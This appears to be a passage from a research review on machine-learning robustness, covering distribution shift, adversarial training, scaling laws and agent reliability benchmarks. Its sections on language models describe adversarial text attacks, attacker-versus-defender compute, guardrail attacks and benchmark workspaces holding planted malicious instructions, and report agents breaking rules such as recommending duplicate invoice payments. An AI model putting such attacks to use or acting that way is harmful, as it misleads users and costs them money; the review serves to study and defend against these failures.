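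Both studies attribute the gain to the training data, and a developer who needs a model for sketches can benefit from it whatever it is called. But the explanation affects how well CLIP should do on other kinds of image. CLIP should keep its advantage on kinds absent from the web, such as images from a new type of hospital scanner, if it has acquired a general ability to cope with change, but the advantage should shrink there if CLIP has mainly seen more kinds of image. The results of Shi and colleagues favour the second explanation, at least for the public models they could test.

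### Predicting OOD loss from ID loss

A developer who plans to scale up a model also wants to know how much OOD performance the extra cost will buy. Scaling laws usually describe a model's loss L with a formula such as

L(N, D) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of training examples. E is a floor that remains however far the developer scales, and the loss above it is the excess loss. The exponents α and β determine how fast the excess shrinks. If data are plentiful and α is 0.3, ten times as many weights halve the excess. If α is 0.1, they remove only about a fifth of it.

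Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, fitted such laws to recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They trained more than 120 networks, with between 20,000 and 200 million weights, on samples from a collection of 2.3 million recordings. They then measured loss on held-out recordings from the same collection and on eleven other datasets. To connect the two, they used a kind of formula that Brandfonbrener and colleagues had introduced in 2025 for relating a model's loss on its pretraining data to its loss on other tasks:

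OOD excess loss ≈ K·(ID excess loss)^κ

K and κ are fitted separately for each OOD dataset. If κ is 1, halving the ID excess also halves the OOD excess. Li and colleagues found κ below 1 in nearly all conditions. They compared two network designs, ResNets and Transformers, and two kinds of training. Supervised models learned to predict six expert-labelled diagnoses, while self-supervised models learned from the signals without labels. The last two columns are calculated from the average exponents.

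| Design and training | Average κ | Cut in OOD excess when ID excess halves | Cut in ID excess needed to halve OOD excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, self-supervised | 0.466 | 28% | 4-fold |
| ResNet, self-supervised | 0.270 | 17% | 13-fold |
| ResNet, supervised | 0.133 | 9% | about 180-fold |
| Transformer, supervised | 0.128 | 8% | about 220-fold |

When κ is below 1, the ratio of OOD to ID excess loss grows as the model improves, much as the ratio of errors grew on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test. OOD loss still fell whenever the researchers enlarged the model or its dataset, but by less than the ID results would suggest.

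The benefit of more training data depended heavily on the training method. Averaged over the OOD datasets, the exponent for the amount of data was 16 times as large for self-supervised Transformers as for supervised ones, and 4 times as large for self-supervised ResNets as for supervised ones. One likely reason is that moderately sized networks could already learn most of what predicts six diagnoses, whereas predicting hidden heartbeats, the Transformers' self-supervised task, favors learning features that may later help with other conditions. Among self-supervised models, ResNets also benefited more from added size than Transformers did. A Transformer would need 288 times as many weights to match the benefit that a ResNet gets from 10 times as many.

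The values of κ are not fully comparable, because ID loss measures something different for each kind of training. For a self-supervised Transformer, it measures how well the model fills in heartbeats, and for a supervised one, how well it predicts diagnoses. A higher κ also doesn't imply a better model, and ResNets generally had the lowest OOD losses however they were trained. Finally, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on labelled examples from each new dataset before testing a model on it. Their exponents therefore describe how useful a model's features are for new tasks. A hospital that installed a finished model without retraining it might see larger losses.

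Some researchers expect scale to hurt performance when conditions change. Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, argues that large models fit patterns that soon stop holding, and that scaling laws don't predict performance on shifted data. The scaling laws fitted to OOD heart recordings are evidence against the second claim. To support the first, Lukas compares two models that predict deaths in intensive care. A neural network's AUC fell from 0.954 in training to 0.760 on later patients, while the AUC of a simple formula with expert-chosen features barely changed, from 0.733 to 0.739. Lukas judges the formula better because its score was more stable. But the neural network was still slightly more accurate on the later patients, so a hospital that cared only about ranking patients by risk would choose it.

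Lukas's stronger point is that old examples become misleading when the relation between inputs and answers changes over time. If fraudsters change their methods every few months, a bank with years of records can use only the last few months of fraud cases, and more computing power does not increase the number of those cases.

### Methods that aim at robustness

Many researchers have tried to improve robustness directly instead of waiting for larger models and datasets. Their methods differ in how much a developer must know about the shift in advance.

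| Method | What the developer needs beforehand |
|---|---|
| Domain adaptation | Data from the new source |
| Training for the worst-performing group | A list of the groups that matter, and usually the group of each training example |
| Domain generalisation | Training data from several sources, marked by source |
| Artificial changes to training images | No data from the new source, but a choice of changes to imitate |
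| Broader training data | No description of the shift, but data that happen to cover it |

Domain adaptation needs the most information, and it helps little when the new data arrive only after the model is deployed. Group distributionally robust optimisation trains the model to minimise the highest average loss in any group. It needs less information, because the developer only has to guess which groups might fare badly.

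Suppose the photographs in the earlier example of two animals are split into those with a misleading background and the rest. A rule based on background is always wrong in the first group and always right in the second, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%, compared with 90% for a rule based on shape, which is equally accurate in both groups. Worst-group training therefore favours the shape rule, but only if the developer already suspected that the background could mislead. Even then, the method can fail in a network large enough to memorise every example, as it did when Sagawa and colleagues gave extra weight to rare groups.

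Domain generalisation is meant for shifts that nobody can describe beforehand. The developer trains on several sources, such as different hospitals, with an algorithm that uses the differences between them, hoping the model will also work on a source it has never seen. Taori and colleagues cite a comparison from about 2020 by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in which ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation) did as well as or better than eight algorithms designed for this purpose. The comparison shows that an algorithm needs to beat carefully run ordinary training on the same data before anyone can credit it with an improvement, though it doesn't show that the aim is impossible.

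Taori and colleagues similarly found that methods for single datasets gave little or no improvement on most natural shifts. Of their 204 ImageNet models, 86 had special training or design meant to make them robust, such as training on distorted images. Many of these became more robust to artificial corruptions such as blur, noise and simulated snow. But robustness to artificial corruptions was only weakly correlated with robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test (r = 0.24), and robustness to adversarial examples was not correlated with it (r = −0.05).

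Even extra training data brought only small gains, at best reducing the loss of accuracy on the rebuilt test from 8.6 points to 7.5. CLIP, which came a year later, brought a much larger gain on that test than anything in the study.

The main exception was ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Combining two methods that artificially alter training images gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on this test. A model trained to resist adversarial examples gained 22.7 points, and it was also 5.7 points more accurate on the renditions than a comparable model without this training. Such methods may help by making a model rely less on fine texture, which changes in a painting but not in a new photograph. The best model with extra training data gained 29.1 points on the same test. A method that helps with one kind of change can therefore be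 useless for another.

### What fine-tuning loses and keeps

Developers often fine-tune a broadly trained model, training it further on examples of their own task. This can remove the advantage that the broad data gave. Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness repeatedly while they fine-tuned large image networks on ImageNet. It rose, peaked and then declined, and by the end it had vanished on the rebuilt ImageNet test. Some remained on ImageNet-R and on photographs of objects with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. Networks that started from random weights never gained any effective robustness.

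At their peak, the pretrained networks differed from ordinary models in which images they got right. Every model in a large comparison group misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images, yet one pretrained network got 237 of these right, about a tenth. The researchers could see no pattern in the 237 images, which came from 198 classes, and suggest that broader pretraining had changed which images were hard for the network.

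One of several attempts to preserve effective robustness through the end of fine-tuning was to mix in examples from the original training data, so that the model would not forget what it had learned. When a small network trained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy stayed at 63% with the mixing and fell to 39% without it. Effective robustness disappeared in both cases, so forgetting was probably not the main cause of the decline.

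Accuracy on both the familiar and the shifted images kept rising during fine-tuning. Effective robustness declined because the accuracy that the trend line predicted on shifted images rose faster than the model's actual accuracy on them. Stopping early to preserve effective robustness would have left a developer with a model that was less accurate on both sets of images.

The analysis with two ID tests suggests that part of the decline comes from how researchers measure robustness. By the usual measure, CLIP models trained on LAION averaged 5.96 points of effective robustness, and fine-tuned ones averaged −1.29. With two ID tests, the averages were 0.00 and 2.01, respectively. A model that has not yet adapted to ImageNet scores lower on it than its general ability would suggest, so it looks robust until fine-tuning raises that score.

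WiSE-FT, a simple change to fine-tuning, may keep more of the gain. It combines a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, and the developer needs no information about the coming shift. In Shi and colleagues' tests, LAION-trained models using WiSE-FT averaged 8.29 points of effective robustness by the usual measure and 4.68 with two ID tests, including 10.21 points on sketches. The gains were inconsistent across test sets, and Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion because it is unclear what counts as the training distribution of a model with combined weights.

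Language models show a similar pattern. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tested more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion weights. The ID test used questions about Wikipedia articles, and 15 other datasets drew on sources such as product reviews, news and medical texts. Among fine-tuned models, neither size nor two training methods designed for robustness made a clear difference to effective robustness. Models given only the question, or the question and a few worked examples, were clearly more robust than fine-tuned ones. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-style models on 1,024 examples instead of 16, effective robustness fell.

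The best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher than the best prompted one on the Wikipedia questions, but the two did about equally well on datasets from other sources. These models are much weaker than current ones, which people mostly use through prompts. But the result gives a company that still fine-tunes a model on its own documents a reason to compare the fine-tuned model with the original on documents from elsewhere.

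## Robustness to inputs chosen by an adversary

Broader training data helped CLIP with sketches and new photographs, but nobody had picked those images to make CLIP fail. An adversary searches for inputs that a model gets wrong. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. When the researchers changed each pixel by up to 30% of the range from black to white, choosing each change to mislead the network, its accuracy fell to 6.4%. In photographs, much smaller changes that people may not notice can have a similar effect.

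### The worst case near each input

A test set contains one version of each image, so average accuracy is weak evidence of how a model handles the many slightly different versions nearby. Those versions can produce very different outputs because small changes to many pixels can add up. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels. Suppose a simple model multiplies each number by a weight, positive or negative but always of the same size, and adds up the results. If every number changes by the same small amount in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically moves about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) as far as one change would move it. If an adversary picks each direction to match the sign of the weight, nothing cancels and the total moves 3,072 times as far. This is about 55 times the effect of random noise of the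 same strength, so even a test on noisy images would give little warning of it.

Adversarial training tries to prepare a model for such changes. For each training example, the training program searches for the permitted change that raises the model's loss the most. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed example. As a formula, the aim is

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

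where θ stands for the weights of the model f, L is the loss, δ is the change to the input x, and Δ is the set of changes that the adversary may make. E is the average over examples. Ordinary training has the same formula without the inner maximum. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually let the adversary change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

If the program could find the true maximum, a loss near zero would guarantee that no permitted change fools the model on those examples. In practice, it takes a limited number of small steps in directions that raise the loss, so a better search may find an input with a higher loss. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way was 87.3% accurate on ordinary images, 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. Accuracy against any such attack is therefore an upper limit on the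 model's true robustness.

To see how much their search might be missing, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The highest losses it reached were all close together, which suggests that attacks of this type would not find much worse, though it doesn't rule out attacks that search differently. The protection also depends on the attack used in training. Networks trained against large one-step changes learned to handle those but had no robustness to attacks with several steps. The digit network trained against changes of up to 30% resisted them well, but its accuracy dropped sharply when changes went slightly beyond that limit.

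### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% accuracy would have reached 95.2% with standard training. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which such a loss is unavoidable, even with unlimited data and computing power.

In their problem, a label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as y only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 does 99.9% of the time. Suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is twice η. That is far too little to flip the sign of the strong feature,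 but it is enough to shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, which makes the weak features look like those of the opposite class.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the strong feature | 95% | 95% |
| Averages the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy | 99% or more | at most 19% |

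The last row can be derived as follows. A classifier that is 99% accurate gets at most one input in 100 wrong. The strong feature is misleading in five inputs out of 100, so the classifier must follow the weak features over the strong one in at least four of those five. After the attack, an input whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an ordinary input of the other class whose strong feature is misleading. The classifier therefore still follows the weak features at least four times out of five, which now gives the wrong answer. Such inputs make up 95% of the total, so it gets at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%, right. In general, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of at most e has an accuracy under attack of at most 19e.

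The weak features predict the label wherever nobody tampers with them, so they are not shortcuts in the earlier sense, and a developer who expects no adversary should use them. Tsipras and colleagues built this problem so that no classifier could be both highly accurate and robust, and their theorem doesn't show that classifying photographs has the same limit. People seem to be both accurate and robust when they recognize everyday objects. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because those models use fragile features that people ignore.

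Their experiments on real images partly fit the theory. With few training examples, adversarial training could raise ordinary accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. With more examples, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports a related pattern across 18 ImageNet models. In its fitted formula, as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the size of the change needed to fool a model falls by about two thirds.

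### How much data and how large a model

Even where a robust and accurate classifier exists, finding it may take more data than finding one that is only accurate. Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that each form a bell-shaped cloud of points in d dimensions, with an adversary who can change every coordinate slightly. According to the summary in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), robust classification needs more examples than ordinary classification, by a factor that grows at least as fast as √d. At the √d rate, images with four times as many pixels would double the factor.

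The extra data would solve the problem in this setting, but not in the example by Tsipras and colleagues. Even then, more data may not make a robust model as accurate as an ordinary one. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof by Chen and others that a larger training set can widen the accuracy gap between the two.

Robustness may also need a larger model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on how steep a model must be if it fits its training data very closely. They measure steepness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

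Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd/p)

where n is the number of training examples, d the number of input dimensions and p the number of parameters. A model with p = n has about enough parameters to memorise the labels, but its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √d. To keep the constant from growing with d, the model needs about nd parameters. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is about 150 million instead of 50,000.

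The theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise, and that the model fits them more closely than it could without fitting the noise. It also assumes that the output varies smoothly with the parameters. Its main assumption about the inputs is isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function of them is nearly constant. For a function f with Lipschitz constant L,

P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²))

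where c is a constant of the distribution. With d = 3,072 and c = L = 1, the output differs from its average by 0.1 or more with a probability of less than one in two million. A single smooth function therefore has almost no chance of matching random noise in the labels. A large family of functions contains more candidates, and one of them may match the noise while staying smooth, which is why the number of parameters matters.

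*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* later dropped the assumption about the inputs, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extended the theorem to other cases, such as training examples that depend on one another. The constants in the 2026 paper are too small for the bound to be very informative about any particular network. For a model with as many parameters as CIFAR-10 has training images, the guaranteed minimum steepness is below about 0.1, and a model with that steepness would be very smooth. The theorem is better evidence about how the required size grows with n and d. Having enough parameters is also only a necessary condition for smoothness, so a model that has them may still be steep.

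Experiments by Mądry and colleagues are consistent with the idea that a network needs more capacity to be robust. Very small networks trained against a strong attack gave the same answer for every image, although they could learn the task when trained without the attack. Larger networks reached lower losses under attack.

### Scaling up adversarial training

CIFAR-10 has been the main test of how far larger models and datasets can take this. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, note that the best accuracy under attack rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. To find out how much of that more computing power could buy, they trained 320 networks with different sizes, training lengths, attack strengths and loss functions, and with or without a million synthetic images. They fitted the best results at each level of compute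 with a power law:

accuracy under attack ∝ compute^0.01

With this exponent, ten times as much compute would raise accuracy from 60% to 61.4%, and reaching 70% would take about five million times as much. That last figure is very sensitive to rounding. If the exponent were 0.014, which also rounds to 0.01, it would be about 60,000 times. Either way, adding compute alone does little to improve accuracy.

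Debenedetti and colleagues had trouble reproducing earlier results. Using the settings of a published model with 63.6% accuracy under attack, they got 59.9%, so unrecorded details may matter more than a large increase in compute. Scaling improved accuracy under attack considerably more when they added synthetic images, but they used only one set of a million images.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, went much further with synthetic data. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images, varying both the number and quality of the images. Their main formula has the same form as the scaling law in the previous section, with a floor on the loss that depends on image quality.

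They used these fits to balance the size of the network against the amount of data. One of their networks beat the previous record for accuracy under attack by about one percentage point, with the same training compute and less than a third as many weights. Their best network, trained on 500 million images, was 73.7% accurate under attack, a record in 2024, and 93.7% accurate on ordinary images. Both figures were well above those of 2017, so the amount of ordinary accuracy lost in making a network robust is not fixed. But the best standard models were close to 100% accurate on ordinary images, and even the most robust network still misclassified more than a quarter of the attacked images.

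Bartoldson and colleagues' fits also predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images as good as real ones. They estimate that human performance is also about 90%. Getting a network to about that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which could be close to a billion times as many as their best network took (over 10²¹). They estimate that 25,000 of the leading chips of the time would need about 3,000 years to do this. They conclude that most of any further progress would have to come from better algorithms and network designs.

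This agrees with the earlier study that extra compute brings little improvement, but the two differ in what they predict for much larger amounts of compute. A pure power law would eventually predict more than 100% accuracy, while a formula with a floor on the loss predicts a plateau. Neither study observed accuracies anywhere near 90%, so the plateau is an extrapolation.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

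Part of the predicted ceiling may come from the benchmark. Three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked test images that the team's best network got wrong, and judged that 727 no longer showed a recognisable example of the labelled object. Some had become ambiguous, and others now clearly showed something else. It is not obvious that a model should still give the original label for these images.

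| | All attacked images | Without the 727 disputed images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.7% | 79.5% |
| Estimated upper limit for people | 90.5% | 96.5% |

The human figures assume that people would correctly classify every image that the network got right. The raters were a few members of the research team. The attack was designed to fool the network, so the figures don't measure how people would do against an attack designed for human vision. Still, the study gives good reason to think that 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark. Disputed images explain only a small part of the network's failures, since it still gets about one in five of the undisputed images wrong.

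### Language models: the costs of attack and defence

In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) tested whether size alone makes language models more robust. They fine-tuned models of different sizes for tasks such as detecting spam and judging whether a film review was positive. They then added a short piece of text to each input, chosen to make the model answer wrongly without changing the right answer. Larger models tended to be more robust, but the effect was weak. In another case of underspecification, changing the random seed or starting from a slightly earlier version of the same model could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase.

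*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024; presented at a major conference in 2025), the team's larger study, covered models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion weights. It measured the share of correctly classified inputs that an attack turned into errors. On film reviews, this share was almost 100% for the smallest model and under 20% for one with 12 billion weights. On spam classification, a model with 6.7 billion weights did worse than one with 124 million. On a task of comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

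The trends were much clearer with adversarial training. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to become equally robust, but each round took so much more compute that they needed more in total. A larger model therefore has the advantage when attacked examples are scarcer than compute, for example when people have to write them by hand.

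The defence worked against some new attacks but not others. After training on attacks that added text at the end of an input, large models also resisted most attacks that placed the text nine tenths of the way through, while small models improved more slowly or stopped improving. The training did not reliably protect models of any size when the added text came at the beginning.

A falling success rate at a fixed attack strength can also be misleading, because attackers can use more compute too. More attack compute steadily raised the success rate, with or without adversarial training. Howe and colleagues estimated how much compute an attacker would need for a 2% success rate on spam after different amounts of adversarial training. For every model size, the compute the attacker needed grew more slowly than the compute the defender used. If it grew with the square root of the defender's compute,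 for example, a defender who used 100 times as much would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much.

Attacks on larger models, however, required more compute for a given amount of defence. If this shift continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This projection rests on one defence and a few attacks on classifiers, and faster training methods or several defences together could change how much compute each side needs. The defender also trains the model only once, while these attacks needed a new search for every input, so the comparison depends on how many inputs an attacker has to alter. An attacker who needs only one success can concentrate all their compute on it.

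More recently, *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and similarly found that the benefit of size varied with the type of attack. Howe and colleagues also report that the most capable models remained vulnerable to attacks on their safety guardrails, despite developers' concerted efforts to prevent them.

### A theory in which larger models are safer

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, offer a more optimistic theory. It concerns in-context learning, in which a language model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt. An adversary may shift the distribution of tasks by a distance of up to ρ. The model's average loss under the worst such shift is then at most

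ordinary loss + C₁·ρ·√(d/m) + ρ²/(2√N) + a term of order 1/N

where m measures the model's capacity, d is the number of dimensions of the task, N is the number of examples in the prompt and C₁ doesn't depend on ρ, m or N. For a given tolerable increase in loss, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the largest safe shift grows with √m. Four times the capacity would make a model safe against shifts twice as large.

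The bound supports this only while its second term is a larger penalty than its third. The third term doesn't depend on m, so with 16 examples and a tolerable increase of 0.1, that term alone limits the guaranteed safe shift to about 0.9, however large the model. The proof covers only a network with a single, simplified layer that solves linear problems with Gaussian randomness, and Zhang and colleagues say that extending it to real language models is an open question.

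They also tested 21 real models with up to 7 billion weights by mislabeling some of the examples in the prompt. In one family, the model with 0.5 billion weights stayed at least 70% accurate with up to 44% of the labels wrong. That limit rose to 51% at an intermediate size and 59% at 3 billion weights. With a different number of examples, however, the 7-billion-weight model did slightly worse than the 3-billion-weight one. A model that is still accurate when over half the labels are wrong is probably relying on what it already knew about the task, which the theory doesn't cover.

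The theory and the FAR.AI experiments are compatible because they concern different adversaries. The theory concerns a model's average loss when an adversary shifts the tasks by a limited distance. In the experiments, the attacker searches for an error on each input and can extend the search. The theory shows that capacity can help in a simplified case, but the experiments are more direct evidence about models under attack, and in them size helped reliably only when combined with adversarial training.

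### Superhuman Go programs

Very strong average performance doesn't remove the weakness either. Howe and colleagues cite 2023 work by Wang and others in which simple attacks succeeded against superhuman Go programs, mainly KataGo. The attackers trained an opponent that was poor at ordinary Go but could steer KataGo into positions it misjudged. Researchers then tried to repair KataGo, partly by training it on such games. The repairs stopped known attacks, but newly trained opponents still found ways to win. Go should be a favourable case for the defender, since its rules are fixed and both sides can play only legal moves.

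## Whether more capable language models fail less often and more predictably

KataGo lost to opponents trained to find its weaknesses, but most people who use a language model need to know how often it fails on ordinary requests and whether they can predict which ones. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) found that larger models with more training in following instructions avoided fewer questions than their predecessors and gave more wrong answers. It also found no range of easy tasks on which the models made no errors. Those models are now several generations old, and later studies have measured newer ones in more detail.

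### Repeated attempts at the same task

Two agents with the same success rate can differ a good deal in reliability, like the two tumour detectors that were both 99% accurate. Suppose a steady agent and an erratic agent both score 60% on average. The steady agent always solves the same six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four, while the erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving each task.

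Running each task k times tells them apart. If p is the chance of success on a given task and the runs are independent, then

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = average over tasks of p^k

Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in k runs, and pass^k is the share it completes in all k runs. With five runs, the steady agent scores 60% on both measures, while the erratic agent scores 99% on pass@5 and 8% on pass^5.

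Real agents fall somewhere in between. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks in Mac applications such as Calendar and Terminal. The best setup solved 85.2% of the tasks at least once in four runs, but only 58.6% in all four. It failed about 15% of the tasks every time and had mixed results on about 27%. The 85.2% may matter most to someone who can check each result and run the agent again, but 58.6% is the better guide when an agent runs overnight unsupervised.

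Much of the agents' success on this benchmark also came from prewritten instructions. OpenClaw, a software framework that lets a model operate a computer, includes instructions for common tasks. On tasks that these instructions covered, Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw succeeded 89.4% of the time, compared with 55.9% for a plain agent that worked from screenshots. On other tasks, OpenClaw lost its advantage, and most models did worse with it than without it.

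### Two years of models on twelve measures

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more accurate. The team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers, such as refunds and booking changes. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

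Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences in parallel computation. The researchers also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, with altered data formats, and with artificial tool failures at a rate of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They calculated twelve measures in four groups from the results.

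| Group | What it covers | Result for newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, actions and costs stay the same across runs | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool failures, format changes and rewording | High for failures and formats in most models, uneven for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches success | Better calibration, mixed results on telling successes from failures |
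| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how serious the violations are | Fewer violations |

Overall reliability, an average of the first three groups, improved only slightly over two years of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's customer-service tasks may make consistent behaviour easier because they are more structured.

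Results on predictability were mixed because an agent can be well calibrated and still give no warning of a particular failure, like the forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every morning. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, the probability that a random success received higher confidence than a random failure. This is the same measure, AUC, that Zech and colleagues used for pneumonia detectors. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. A company that wanted to send an agent's doubtful results to a human reviewer would need good discrimination, which better calibration alone does not provide.

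Consistency improved least. The team's online dashboard, Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, describes the gap between pass@k and pass^k as substantial for every model. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action across runs but in a different order, and their computation use varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to reach a solution.

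The definition of consistency may explain part of this. If p̂ is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p̂ − 1)². An agent that fails every run therefore gets a perfect score of 1. The table shows three agents, each with the same chance of success on every task, measured over a very large number of runs.

| Success rate on every task | Outcome consistency | Chance that five runs all succeed |
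|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.001% |
| 50% | 0 | 3% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 59% |

An agent whose success rate improves from 10% to 50% becomes more useful, but its consistency score falls to zero. A small model counts as consistent on every task it never solves. Larger models' inconsistency is still a real problem for their users, but the comparison with small models is weaker evidence against scale than it first appears. Pass^k is a safer guide because only repeated success raises it.

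The safety results were more encouraging. On τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because averaging can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still get a safety score of 0.99.

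The study is limited to two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and it relied on a language model to judge safety violations. Running the agents at a temperature of zero may also make them look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Errors in the benchmark can make an agent look overconfident, because a task it confidently solves is marked as a failure when the answer key is wrong. Removing the 24 faulty airline tasks noticeably improved the calibration scores.

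### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs to be measured separately from capability, because current models are far from perfect. They accept that a model that always succeeds would not need a separate measurement, since it is perfectly consistent, and perfectly calibrated if it always reports full confidence. But they expect that models will probably stay far from perfect for the foreseeable future, because benchmark designers keep producing harder tests as models improve.

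An agent's accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is close to perfect. If an agent's average failure rate over five runs is e, the share of tasks with at least one failure is at most 5e. At 99% accuracy, at least 95% of tasks must therefore succeed in all five runs. At 70% accuracy, the share that succeeds in all five could be anywhere from 0% to 70%. The objection is right about agents with very high accuracy, but in the range where most agents work today, accuracy barely constrains consistency.

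The reply about harder tests is less convincing. A new benchmark does not make a firm's invoices harder to process, so models could approach perfect accuracy on a fixed set of everyday tasks even while scoring low on the newest tests.

The best AI agents still fail more than a third of the tasks in ShellBench, a benchmark that the OpenClaw Foundation and several partners launched in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*, reports that its 100 tasks include reconciling expenses, booking venues and answering long email threads. Each task comes with a cluttered workspace of receipts, spreadsheets and outdated records, and some workspaces contain malicious instructions. Twelve models made 53,100 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished 62.5% of its tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 finished 61.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol finished 61.4%.

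To complete a task, an agent had to meet all of its criteria. Ninety of the tasks had 721 criteria in total, about eight each. An agent that met each criterion with an independent probability of 94% would complete only 61% of eight-criterion tasks. In one task about planning a dinner party, agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but met every requirement in only 152. They failed most often because they left out the files that supported the budget and timing. Omissions of this kind caused 51% of all failures. A person who could quickly spot a missing file might find these agents more useful than the headline score suggests.

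About one in ten of the 26,151 attempts that met every criterion for correctness still failed a safety check. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect invoice payments in 40.3% of attempts.

Astra succeeded at least once in three identical runs on 75.1% of tasks, and in all three on 48.8%. If its chance of success had been 62.5% on every task, these figures would have been 95% and 24%. Most of its failures were therefore concentrated on particular tasks, which makes them easier to anticipate, but on about a quarter of the tasks it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

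Results also depended on the software around the model. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.2 in one environment and worse in another, and that Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one and 38.1% in the other. These are press accounts of a benchmark whose full paper is still pending. The benchmark's developers did not test the models inside the companies' own consumer apps.

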